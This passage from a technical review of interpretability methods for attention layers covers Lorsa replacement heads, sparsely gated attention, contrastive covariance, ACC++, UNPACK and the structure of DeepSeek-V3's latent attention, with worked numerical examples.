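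Behaviours may also be spread over layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as separate SAEs for the two layers. They take this as significant evidence of shared attention representations. But values are read linearly from the residual stream, so a feature that persists in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 could appear in both layers' values even if the heads use it differently. They had also chosen these two layers because both contain clear induction heads.

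Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues describe two approaches that could. The first trained a wide attention layer to imitate the original with simple QK and OV circuits. It produced some interpretable heads, but the training problems proved too hard to solve. The second, QK diagonalization, trains separate encoders for a head's queries and keys and lets each query feature interact with only one key feature. A hundred of each would then give a hundred terms instead of 10,000. Jermyn and colleagues considered this promising, but Kamath and colleagues' later study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used pairs of residual-stream features instead.

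### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which He and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, returns to the idea of a wide imitation layer. A Lorsa head computes attention weights from queries and keys in the usual way, but its value is a single number and its output always points in the same direction. Its activation at position i is

zʰᵢ = Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ (w_Vʰ · xⱼ)

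and it adds zʰᵢ w_Oʰ to the output. At each position, the layer keeps only the K heads with the largest activations and ignores the others. Training minimises the squared difference from the output of the original attention layer.

Each term in the sum over j is the contribution of one earlier token to the activation. He et al. call these contributions the z pattern. Unlike the attention weights, the z pattern includes what the head reads from each token, so an attention sink may contribute little despite its high weight.

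The researchers also wanted heads with one-dimensional queries and keys, so that each head would match one direction with another. But Lorsa's performance dropped significantly as they reduced the number of QK dimensions, and the drop was steeper below the size used in the original model. So they kept the original size and let groups of Lorsa heads share query and key weights to save parameters. They suggest that some behaviours need many dimensions. An induction head, for example, has to match the current token, whatever it is, with the same token earlier in the text.

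| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query heads per layer | 12 | 32 | 16 |
| Original key-value heads per layer | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | 6,144 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits | 96 | 256 | 128, if grouped the same way |

In Pythia-160M, every 64 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit and therefore one attention pattern, so the replacement is less finely divided than its thousands of heads make it look. He and colleagues point out that such a group is almost identical to an ordinary head, except that only a few of its output dimensions are active at a time. A Lorsa layer thus resembles an attention layer with sparse outputs and eight times as many heads as the original. Training encourages sparsity in what the layer copies, but it does not encourage attention scores that depend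 on only a few features.

### What the sparse heads do

In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues recovered several previously described types of head, often in narrower versions. For example, they found separate heads for induction of last names, abbreviations and Italian text rather than one general induction head. This splitting may reflect the method more than the model, since every Lorsa head can write in only one direction. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by attention mixture and found groups of all sizes, with no natural division into one-dimensional and many-dimensional behaviours.

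The clearest example of attention superposition is an induction head for the word "you". Its behaviour is split almost equally between heads 0 and 7 of layer 5 in the original model, both of which perform induction. Its attention comes mainly from query features for the current token, such as "thank" or "with", interacting with key features for the same word as the previous token and for "you" as the current one. About 25 percent of the learned Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, so if that figure is accurate, most behaviours are not.

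In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of arithmetic heads. When the prompt is "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about 36 to the last position. One responds when the first number is from 27 to 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for 62. This explains what the layer copies from each number more precisely than a list of the original heads would, but not how the model adds the two.

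He and colleagues asked a language model to interpret 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features per layer in Pythia-160M and measured how well the interpretations worked. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, lower in 3 and tied in 15, so Lorsa heads are about as easy to describe as SAE features. The comparison covers only when a head is active and which tokens contribute. It doesn't test explanations of the attention scores in terms of features.

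Lorsa's errors are large in the same layers and on the same tokens as those of SAEs trained on the same attention layers, and they point in similar directions. Both methods may therefore miss the same part of the computation, in which case agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Most Lorsa heads never became active, despite a search for better training settings. *Llamascopium*, the page for OpenMOSS's software, lists later work that traces such dead features to the low-rank structure of attention outputs.

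He et al. call the shared QK circuits a significant limitation and question whether heads that share one can be understood separately. In early attempts, they also failed to find Lorsa heads whose output changes where a later head attends. The Aunt Sally mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on that kind of connection.

### A graph with attention nodes

OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, in which transcoders replace the MLPs and Lorsa layers replace the attention layers, in *Bridging the Attention Gap* on 12 February 2026. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users could generate attribution graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Their example is the Dallas prompt from the earlier section on Gemma, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

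In a transcoder graph, a single edge can run from a "Texas" feature at "Dallas" to a "say Austin" feature at the last word. In the new graph, attention nodes break this edge into steps. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, circles stand for transcoder features and triangles for Lorsa heads. Selecting a triangle opens a dashboard with the head's strongest examples and z patterns, and a side panel lists the features that contribute most to the head's attention.

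This example uses invented numbers to show how to read a triangle at the last word. A "Texas" feature has activation 5 at "Dallas", and the Lorsa head reads 0.4 units from each unit of that feature. If the head's attention weight on "Dallas" is 0.7, the edge from the feature to the triangle is 5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.4. If all other tokens together contribute 0.1, the head's activation is 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. If each unit of the head's output adds 0.6 to the "say Austin" feature, the edge from the triangle to that feature is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

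The side panel is about the attention weight of 0.7. Its pairwise list might show that a "capital city" feature at the last word and the "Texas" feature at "Dallas" together contribute 3 to the attention score. The word "capital" would then affect the answer partly by directing attention to "Dallas". A graph with frozen attention couldn't show this, just as it couldn't show how "National" affected the acronym in the earlier example.

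The panel also has a marginal list, which presumably sums each feature's contributions over all the features it pairs with. This would help when a score consists of many small terms. For example, a query feature that contributes 0.3 with each of 20 key features adds 6 to the score, but none of those pairs would stand out in the pairwise list.

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku needed a separate dictionary for the residual stream, but a full replacement doesn't. The stream is the sum of the token embeddings, the outputs of earlier transcoder features and Lorsa heads, and biases and errors. Each pair can therefore be two nodes already in the graph, and a researcher can trace both further back. However, the lists of pairs are longer. Before layer 13, counting from zero, there are 13 attention layers and 13 MLPs. With 64 active nodes in each, a position has 1,664 nodes, and one score between two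 positions has about 2.8 million pairs. A residual-stream SAE with a hundred active features would give 10,000 pairs.

The edge calculations still use the attention weights as constants, and a panel beside the graph explains those weights. Each list covers one score, so a user who wants to know why the head attended more to "Dallas" than to another token still has to compare two lists.

The attention nodes may add less than these lists do. Jermyn and colleagues added SAE features for attention outputs to transcoder graphs and found them only moderately useful, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it.

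### Shared keys, and attention that may differ from the original

In Qwen3-1.7B, two query heads share each key head. In Lorsa's published design, each QK circuit instead has its own query and key weights, trained to fit the layer's output. Neuronpedia labels the layer-13 replacement as having 16,000 heads, 64 of them active, and an expansion factor of 8. If OpenMOSS grouped the heads as in the earlier models, the replacement has 128 separate key matrices in place of the original 8. The replacements for all 28 attention layers would then have about 3.8 billion parameters in total, more than twice as many as Qwen3-1.7B.

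The earlier comparison with Llama-3.1-8B also omits this sharing, although four query heads share each key head in that model. He and colleagues give the original layer 64 million parameters, the count for a layer with 32 separate key and value heads. The layer has 8 of each, so it has about 40 million parameters.

Ignoring the sharing makes the score easy to calculate, because a Lorsa QK circuit is a fixed matrix (apart from position). But the list then describes the replacement's key, not the original's. To test it on Qwen3-1.7B itself, a researcher would first have to find the original heads that do the same job, then edit the features only in those heads' scores, not in the shared key.

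The main objection to the method is that the replacement may compute the same output in a different way. For example, suppose a text mentions "Sally" twice, with the same feature at both tokens, and the original head gives the first mention a weight of 0.1 and the second 0.8. A Lorsa head with these weights reversed copies the same amount of the feature, so its reconstruction error is zero. But its QK list explains attention to the first mention, while the original head attends mostly to the second.

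Training on many texts should prevent some of these mistakes, because other texts will contain the information at only one position. It can't prevent them where information is regularly repeated across tokens, and He et al. found Lorsa heads in Llama-3.1-8B that spread a topic, such as the presidency, to all later tokens of a sentence. They also report that Lorsa's QK circuits are not simply copies of the original ones. Multi-token transcoders avoid this problem by using the original attention patterns, but they can't be used to explain those patterns.

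A second concern is error accumulation, which led Kamath and colleagues to decide against attention nodes. The Neuronpedia release of the Qwen3-1.7B graphs includes no reconstruction error or faithfulness score that would show whether errors accumulate there too. Each graph therefore needs its own check, starting with the share of influence that comes from error nodes.

### The same method on a chess model

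*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the combination of transcoders and Lorsa in more detail. It replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. The paper reports an L2 error ratio below 0.3 and explained variance above 0.6, with Lorsa doing worse in the middle layers. Explained variance is the share of the variation in a layer's output that the replacement reproduces, so nearly 40 percent could be missing in the worst layers.

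Because chess has exact rules, a program can check the interpretation of a feature. One Lorsa head in layer 8 seems to mark the squares that the player's own bishop can reach. When the head was active on a square, the bishop could reach it 98.7 percent of the time, and the head was active on 85.8 percent of all squares the bishop could reach. Many features cover only part of their supposed concept. For example, one head was active only on squares of the same colour as the king's square, but it missed more than 90 percent of them. Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to one concept, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lorsa heads averaged 3.73, transcoder features 4.15 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05.

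To measure the edges of their graphs, Lin and colleagues subtract a feature from the residual stream, let the network continue normally, and record how much later features and the probability of a move change. The network recomputes its attention after the subtraction, so the edges include effects on where heads attend, which Ameisen and colleagues excluded from their perturbation tests. But an edge doesn't separate those effects from changes in what the heads copy.

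In the main example, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, which depends on support from the bishop on d3. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. The graph shows attention in several layers carrying information about the bishop's control across the board. It also suggests that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations around the pawn on g2. Interventions support both findings.

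These interventions are some evidence that the features matter to the original network. They don't test whether the original heads attend for the reasons found in Lorsa's QK circuits, because subtracting a feature's output doesn't reveal how the network produced it. A board of 64 squares is also too small to test the method on the long texts for which developers changed attention. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues trained their Lorsa layers on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens.

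### Retraining the model to attend sparsely

Instead of imitating a complicated attention layer with a simpler one, researchers can train the model itself to use fewer connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every pair of positions in every head. The gate is open with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−qᵢ · kⱼ))

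and the head multiplies its attention weight by 1 if the gate is open and by 0 if it is closed:

output at i = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ

Softmax alone can make a weight very small but never zero, so some information would always get through. The gates also let a head close every connection at a position and copy nothing, much as the learned sink does in gpt-oss.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a target. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the target and eases when the loss rises above it. Training can start from the weights of an existing model. The researchers found that training was more stable with an extra term that keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

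The gates make one part of QK attribution simpler. The formula above implies

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = qᵢ · kⱼ

so a table of feature pairs adds up exactly to the log-odds that the gate is open, without any reference to other tokens. A score of 5.3 opens the gate 99.5 percent of the time and a score of −3 only about 5 percent. Among the tokens with open gates, the size of the attention weight still depends on the competition in the softmax.

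Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, which both use standard attention. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent. The GPT-2 retraining used texts of 64 tokens. A head has 2,080 possible connections in a text of that length, so 0.22 percent is between four and five connections.

They describe this as retaining the original loss, but they set the targets slightly higher, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. These differences raise perplexity by about 2 and 4 percent. OLMo also largely kept its performance on a selection of benchmarks. The degradation is therefore small but not zero on these tests, and texts of 64 or 512 tokens are too short to show damage to long-range retrieval.

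Draye and colleagues first tested whether the retrained models are easier to explain by looking for the smallest set of components that preserves 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. But these components are whole heads and MLPs, which are mostly not immediately understandable, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

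A second test used attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. To account for 90 percent of an edge's attribution in GPT-2, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. The reduction in pairs matters most for QK attribution, because each pair has its own table to read. Each table could still be as complicated as before, because the training penalises connections between tokens, not the number of features that determine a score.

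The retrained model's circuits may also differ from the original's. In an introductory example, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention connections. Both gave correct sums, but the penalized model used a short, readable circuit while the other spread information over all the tokens, so an explanation of the penalized model would be wrong for the other. Keeping a retrained model's predictions close to the original's doesn't solve this problem, because the two small models also gave the same answers.

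The objection no longer applies if the developer deploys the sparse model and explains that one. The developer would then have to accept the higher loss and repeat the behavioural tests on the new model. The sparse model would not save computation, because it has to compare each query with every key to determine which gates to open.

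## Three methods that explain attention without a trained feature dictionary

QK attribution needs a new dictionary for each new model, and every dictionary leaves part of the residual stream unexplained, as the error nodes in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs showed. The unexplained share is larger for an attention score than for a single residual stream, because the score multiplies terms from two streams. If features accounted for 90 percent of the query and 90 percent of the key along the direction that a head matches, feature pairs would account for only 81 percent of the score.

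Three methods from 2026 don't need a trained feature dictionary. Contrastive covariance compares queries and keys from examples a researcher has chosen. ACC++ takes its directions from a head's weight matrices. UNPACK uses whole heads and MLPs as its units.

### Contrasting tokens that match with tokens that don't

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a guess about what a head matches, such as the category of a word. For each query q they take two kinds of key: k⁺ from a token that fits the query, and k⁻ from a token that doesn't. Multiplying every number in the query by every number in the key gives a square table, q kᵀ. They average these tables over many prompts and subtract:

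C⁺ = average of q k⁺ᵀ

C⁻ = average of q k⁻ᵀ

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Subtracting C⁻ from C⁺ cancels anything that the matched and mismatched pairs have in common. Suppose queries and keys have three numbers each. The first is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, the second is +1 or −1 for some unrelated property, and the third is always 1. The product of the first numbers is always 1 in matched pairs and −1 in mismatched pairs. In both kinds of pair, the product of the second numbers averages 0 and the product of the third is always 1. The diagonal of C⁺ is (1, 0, 1), that of C⁻ is (−1, 0, 1), and that of ΔC is (2, 0, 0). All other entries average zero, so only the direction for the category is left.

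In a real head, a property is rarely confined to one number. Lee and colleagues therefore apply a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of paired directions with strengths:

ΔC = Σₘ σₘ uₘ vₘᵀ

They keep enough of the strongest pairs to account for 99 percent of the sum of the squared entries of ΔC. The number of pairs kept is the rank of the feature. The u's of these pairs span the feature's subspace in query space, and the v's span its subspace in key space.

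This is closely related to subtracting the table for "Lou" from the table for "Sue". A score is the dot product of a query and a key, so the sum of the diagonal of ΔC equals the average score of matched pairs minus the average score of mismatched pairs. The contrast therefore explains why a head gives higher scores to one kind of token than to another, averaged over many prompts.

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads to find, among 16 items, the one that matched a selector on two hidden properties, and then report its label. The researchers had built the vectors themselves, so they knew each property's rank, the number of dimensions it needed. The method recovered the correct ranks as long as the two properties together fitted into the head's 8 or 16 dimensions. When they didn't fit, the head packed them into overlapping directions, and the method recovered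 the wrong ranks. Real heads may well have more properties to match than dimensions, but how often they pack them this way is unknown.

The researchers also swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both properties moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size generally moved much less.

### Categories and boxes

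Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. One experiment used "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. The researchers built 2,000 prompts and chose the three heads that most favoured the requested items. For each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, ΔC had rank one.

That rank may partly result from how ΔC is constructed. If the query for "fruits" is nearly the same vector in every prompt, ΔC is nearly the outer product of that vector and the average difference between the two kinds of key, which always has rank one. The five directions together give better evidence, because queries line up with the keys of their own category in the subspace they span. Swapping the keys' components in this five-dimensional subspace shifted attention, for example from fruits to animals, far more than swapping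 those in a random subspace did. Some attention did not move, so these heads also respond to something else.

The other experiment used nine statements such as "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about one of the objects. A model could find the box by order (jam came second, so the answer is the second box) or by the object's identity. To isolate order, the researchers always asked about the same object, shuffled the statements and contrasted the box in the matching place with the other boxes. To isolate identity, they replaced the jam with a pen in a copy of the prompt and contrasted the keys of the same box in the two versions.

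The order subspace usually had two or three dimensions and the identity subspace nine or ten. Swapping the keys' components in either subspace moved some attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. This is good evidence that the heads use both kinds of information. Unlike the Aunt Sally experiment, though, these tests measure attention within the chosen heads, so they don't establish how much the model's answer depends on it.

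Once the subspaces are known, Lee and colleagues can split any score exactly. They project the query onto the order subspace, project what remains onto the identity subspace, and keep the rest as unexplained:

q = q_order + q_identity + q_rest

The dot product of each part with a key gives that part's share of the score. Any overlap between the subspaces counts towards order, because the researchers project it out first. In an invented example, the shares for two boxes could be:

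| | Box Z (correct) | Box O |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 2 | 0.5 |
| Identity | 3 | 1 |
| Unexplained | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 9 | 5.5 |

Although 44 percent of the score for box Z is unexplained, that part is the same for both boxes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The unexplained part matters only to the extent that it varies between tokens. In a real example from the paper, the breakdown also showed that the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another. These mistakes were hard to see in the attention weights.

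### Directions from the head's own weights

Contrastive covariance can only find properties that someone thought to contrast. Franco and Crovella avoid this limitation with attention-causal communication (ACC), which takes its candidate directions from the weights. When a head attends to a particular token, they look for a small set of earlier components and a small subspace such that, if those components had written nothing into that subspace, the head would not have attended to that token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version, ACC++.

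Both versions apply an SVD to the head's QK matrix:

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

Each query direction now interacts with exactly one key direction, so a head with 64-dimensional queries has only 64 terms, far fewer than a table of feature pairs. The drawback is that one feature can be spread over several directions, because singular directions are always perpendicular to one another and a model's features need not be. In one trace from Gemma-2 2B, the embedding of "Dallas" appears as two signals with slightly different meanings.

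Each term can be divided further among the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream. In ACC++, a candidate signal is what one component wrote along one singular direction. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 9, counting from zero, comes after 108 heads, 9 MLPs and the embedding. These 118 components and 64 singular directions give 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates for the query side alone.

### Replacing the stand-in for the softmax

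To rank the candidates, Franco and Crovella used relative attention, their linear stand-in for the softmax. With n for the number of tokens that the head can attend to, it is

rᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − (1 / (n − 1)) Σₖ≠ⱼ sᵢₖ

Relative attention is linear, so the contributions of all signals add up to it. It is always positive for a token that receives more than an equal share of attention. But because it uses an average, a strongly competing token counts no more than any other.

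Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens. The target scores 5, one rival scores 4 and the other eight score 0, so the target's attention weight is 0.70. One signal adds 3 to both the target and the rival, and another adds 2 to the target only.

| | Shared signal | Target-only signal |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to relative attention | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Contribution by integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.41 |
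| Target's attention weight if removed | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Relative attention ranks the shared signal higher, but removing the other signal has a larger effect. ACC++ instead applies integrated gradients to the real softmax. It raises all scores gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each signal changes the target's weight along the way. In the example, this ranks the two signals correctly.

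Franco and colleagues then remove signals in order of rank, separately for the query side and the key side, until the attention weight falls below a threshold, usually 1.5 to 2.5 times an equal share. The removed signals become edges of a graph, and the procedure repeats for each earlier attention head that wrote one of these signals. The procedure starts from the components that directly affect the answer and needs only one run of the model.

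For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the change of method reduced the average graph from 688 components and 7,086 edges to 87 components and 215 edges. In GPT-2 small, the number of components fell from 205 to 85. The smaller graphs overlapped with circuits from earlier studies about as well as the larger ones did, so most of the removed components and edges were probably unnecessary. Removing the signals also changed task performance much more than removing random ones did.

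The prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas allows a direct comparison between ACC++ and transcoder graphs. In Gemma-2 2B, the layer 17 MLP writes a signal at "is" that makes head 5 of layer 18 attend to "Dallas", and that head moves information about "Austin" to the end of the prompt. A frozen-attention graph leaves out the MLP's effect on where the head attends. But ACC++ stops at MLPs, so it doesn't explain why the layer 17 MLP wrote the signal. A transcoder can trace that kind of step.

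### Different prompts, different circuits

The method needs only one run per prompt, so comparing thousands of prompts is practical. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 indirect-object sentences, with 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. They measured how many combinations of edge and singular direction each pair of graphs shared.

In GPT-2 small, the graphs fell into two clear groups by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M they grouped by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither division was sharp. The comparison treats each signal as present or absent, so small differences near the threshold may exaggerate the distance between two prompts. This exaggeration alone would not easily produce groups that follow the templates so closely.

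A well-known head in GPT-2 small, head 9 of layer 9, copies the recipient's name to the output whether the recipient is named first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9 matches that signal. When the recipient is named first, that signal can't identify the recipient, so the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Because the head uses different signals to attend to the right name, an explanation of its attention in one sentence may be wrong for another.

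The researchers found a similar pattern across languages. On 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, the multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components in every language, but some signals were specific to one language. Differences between circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with the syntactic distance between languages, although this is based on only six pairs of languages.

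### Following credit back through the keys

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, use coarser units. Their method, UNPACK, holds the query fixed and divides the key's residual stream among the components that wrote it. If cₘⱼ is what component m wrote at position j, the score is

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ xᵢᵀ W_QK cₘⱼ

Contributions that are equal for every token cancel in the softmax, so Chen and colleagues measure a component's influence by the standard deviation of its contributions across positions.

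UNPACK then passes credit for an answer backwards through the model. At each head, the credit can continue through the key, the query or the value, and a similar rule applies to the MLPs. This produces a list of paths from input tokens to the answer, each with positive or negative credit.

The scores take fairly little compute. Their number grows with the square of the number of layers and in proportion to the number of heads per layer and the length of the text. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need roughly 650,000 scores for a 20-token prompt and 3.3 billion for 100,000 tokens, each involving a full residual-stream vector. The number of paths grows much faster with depth, so the method drops paths with little credit.

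Chen and colleagues tested six variants on 100 sentences of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The best variant gave the most credit to the recipient's name in 97 percent of the sentences, while its counterpart that followed only keys did so in 21 percent. The recipient's name is also the answer, so a high rank could simply reflect copying. A more demanding test compared two mentions of the giver's name, because earlier work had shown that the repeated mention triggers a mechanism that works against choosing that name. When the researchers traced credit for the giver's name as the answer, the first mention received 22.2 percent and the second 7.3 percent. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name in the second position received 23.9 percent when it was the answer.

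The method also recovered three known connections between types of head, each in at least 95 percent of traces. For this test, however, the researchers chose the expected pathway (key, query or value) in advance and counted a connection as recovered if it ranked in the top 100. In five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention again received more credit than the second.

UNPACK's main weakness for explaining attention is that its variants that follow all three pathways give each a fixed weight of one third. UNPACK can rank the components that influenced a key, but it can't measure whether a head mattered because of where it attended or what it copied.

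### Short prompts and few of the newer designs

| | Contrastive covariance | ACC++ | UNPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2 2B, mGPT | GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M to 6.9B |
| Grouped-query attention | Both models | Gemma-2 2B | None |
| RoPE | Both models | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2 2B | Pythia models |
| Sliding windows | None | Gemma-2 2B | None |
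| Main adaptation | None described | Biases and RoPE moved into the residual stream | Normalisation denominators held fixed |
| Typical prompt | A list of 25 or more items, or nine statements and a question | One or two sentences | One or two sentences |

Grouped-query attention doesn't change the algebra of any of the three methods, just as it doesn't for QK attribution. But ACC++ applies a separate SVD to each query head, so heads that share a key generally decompose it into different directions. A label for a key direction in one head therefore doesn't carry over to the other heads in its group.

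To handle RoPE, the original ACC used a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. ACC++ uses one matrix per head and applies the rotation to the residual stream before multiplying by that matrix. This works if the query and key matrices have full rank, a condition Franco and colleagues checked. However, a fixed singular direction then corresponds to a different direction in the unrotated residual stream at each position.

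Lee and colleagues don't specify whether they take queries and keys before or after the rotation. If they take them before, the parts of a score don't add up to the score the model uses. If they take them after, the order subspace may partly reflect position in the text, because statements later in the order also appear later in the text.

No experiment tests the effect of a sliding window. The sentences traced in Gemma-2 2B have about twenty tokens, far fewer than its window. For longer texts, ACC++ would have to count only the tokens inside the window when setting its threshold. With a factor of 2.5, the threshold is 12.5 percent for 20 tokens, 0.24 percent for a window of 1,024 and 0.0025 percent for a global layer over 100,000 tokens. Franco and colleagues chose the factor from short prompts and leave a more general rule to future work. Their formulas also omit Gemma 2's soft-capping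 of scores before the softmax, though this matters little for small scores.

### What still needs a label

A list of feature pairs comes with a description of each feature, drawn from the texts that activate it. With contrastive covariance, the description is the contrast the researcher chose, and its accuracy depends on how well the examples are matched. In the HeadVis study, a Zambian feature drew a head's attention to the word "a". Contrastive covariance would probably have missed this feature, because nobody would have thought to contrast that word with others.

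ACC++ doesn't require a hypothesis in advance, but the signals it finds have no labels. Franco and colleagues had one language model propose a label for each signal from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, and another judge whether the label fitted. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its label reliably more often for the signal's strongest excerpts than for random ones. By this lenient standard, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The median accuracy of the judgements was 0.60 to 0.70. Guessing would give 0.50, and earlier work reported 0.76 for SAE features.

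Labelling the signals also uses up some of the computing time saved by not training a dictionary. Tracing a prompt takes 5 to 10 seconds on a CPU for the two smallest models and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma-2 2B, but labelling about 51,000 signals from the three models took about five days on four GPUs.

UNPACK returns only the names of components and pathways. On GPT-2 small, it finds that certain heads, including head 6 of layer 8, influence the queries of the heads that copy the recipient's name. ACC++ finds the same connection in the sentence about Jack and Kelly, with a signal labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. The excerpts where that signal is strongest include variable names such as "col2" and the protein name "IRS-2", so the label fits a pattern much broader than people's names.

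## DeepSeek-V3: keys and values compressed into one latent vector

DeepSeek-V3 shares keys and values more widely than the Qwen models do. It uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), in which the 128 query heads in each of its 61 layers all derive their keys and values from the same 512-number latent vector for each token. Researchers can still split each head's score into pairs of features. But editing the latent vector affects every head in the layer, and hardly anyone has yet studied attention inside an MLA model.

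### From one latent vector to 128 heads

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation. A layer starts from the normalised residual stream xⱼ, which has 7,168 numbers. A down-projection matrix W_D reduces it to 512 numbers, and the layer divides these by their root mean square, rⱼ:

cⱼ = W_D xⱼ / rⱼ

Each head h then has two up-projection matrices of its own, which turn the latent vector into a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

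kʰⱼ = W_UKʰ cⱼ

vʰⱼ = W_UVʰ cⱼ

These keys contain no information from RoPE. The layer computes a second, shorter key directly from the residual stream and rotates only that one:

k′ⱼ = R(j) W_KR xⱼ

All 128 heads share this rotary key. The model also computes queries from a latent vector, c′ᵢ = W_DQ xᵢ / ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is again a root mean square. Each head uses c′ᵢ to compute a content query qʰᵢ = W_UQʰ c′ᵢ and a rotary query q′ʰᵢ = R(i) W_QRʰ c′ᵢ.

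| | Numbers per token | Separate for each head? | Stored in the KV cache? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value latent | 512 | No | Yes |
| Content key | 128 | Yes | No |
| Value | 128 | Yes | No |
| Rotary key | 64 | No | Yes |
| Query latent | 1,536 | No | No |
| Content query | 128 | Yes | No |
| Rotary query | 64 | Yes | No |

The cache therefore holds 576 numbers per token and layer. Storing separate keys and values for 128 heads would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers, about 57 times as many. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. A GQA model with heads of the same size would need to have only about two key-value heads per layer for its cache to be this small.

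During generation, the model doesn't need to rebuild the keys from the cache. The dot product of a content query and a content key can be rearranged:

qʰᵢ · (W_UKʰ cⱼ) = ((W_UKʰ)ᵀ qʰᵢ) · cⱼ

The model can apply the up-projection to the query once and then compare the result with every stored latent vector. *TransMLA* calls this the "Absorb" operation and points out that the latent vector then works like one large key-value head shared by every query head. Each comparison uses 576 numbers instead of 192, so the model does more arithmetic, but it reads less memory.

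The separate rotary key makes this shortcut possible. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that ordinary RoPE would put a rotation between the query matrix and the key's up-projection. Because the rotation changes with distance, the two matrices could no longer be merged, and the model would need much more computation for each new token.

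### A content term and a position term

A head's score adds the two dot products (and divides the total by a constant, √192):

sʰᵢⱼ = qʰᵢ · kʰⱼ + q′ʰᵢ · k′ⱼ

Substituting the definitions gives

content term = xᵢᵀ Mʰ xⱼ / (ρᵢ rⱼ), where Mʰ = W_DQᵀ (W_UQʰ)ᵀ W_UKʰ W_D

position term = xᵢᵀ Pʰ(j − i) xⱼ / ρᵢ, where Pʰ(j − i) = W_DQᵀ (W_QRʰ)ᵀ R(j − i) W_KR

If we hold ρᵢ and rⱼ at their recorded values, both terms are bilinear in the two residual streams. QK attribution therefore works as before. A feature m at the query position and a feature n at the key position, with activations aₘ and aₙ and decoder vectors uₘ and uₙ, contribute

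aₘ aₙ [ uₘᵀ Mʰ uₙ / (ρᵢ rⱼ) + uₘᵀ Pʰ(j − i) uₙ / ρᵢ ]

Frozen-attention graphs also carry over. The head's output is

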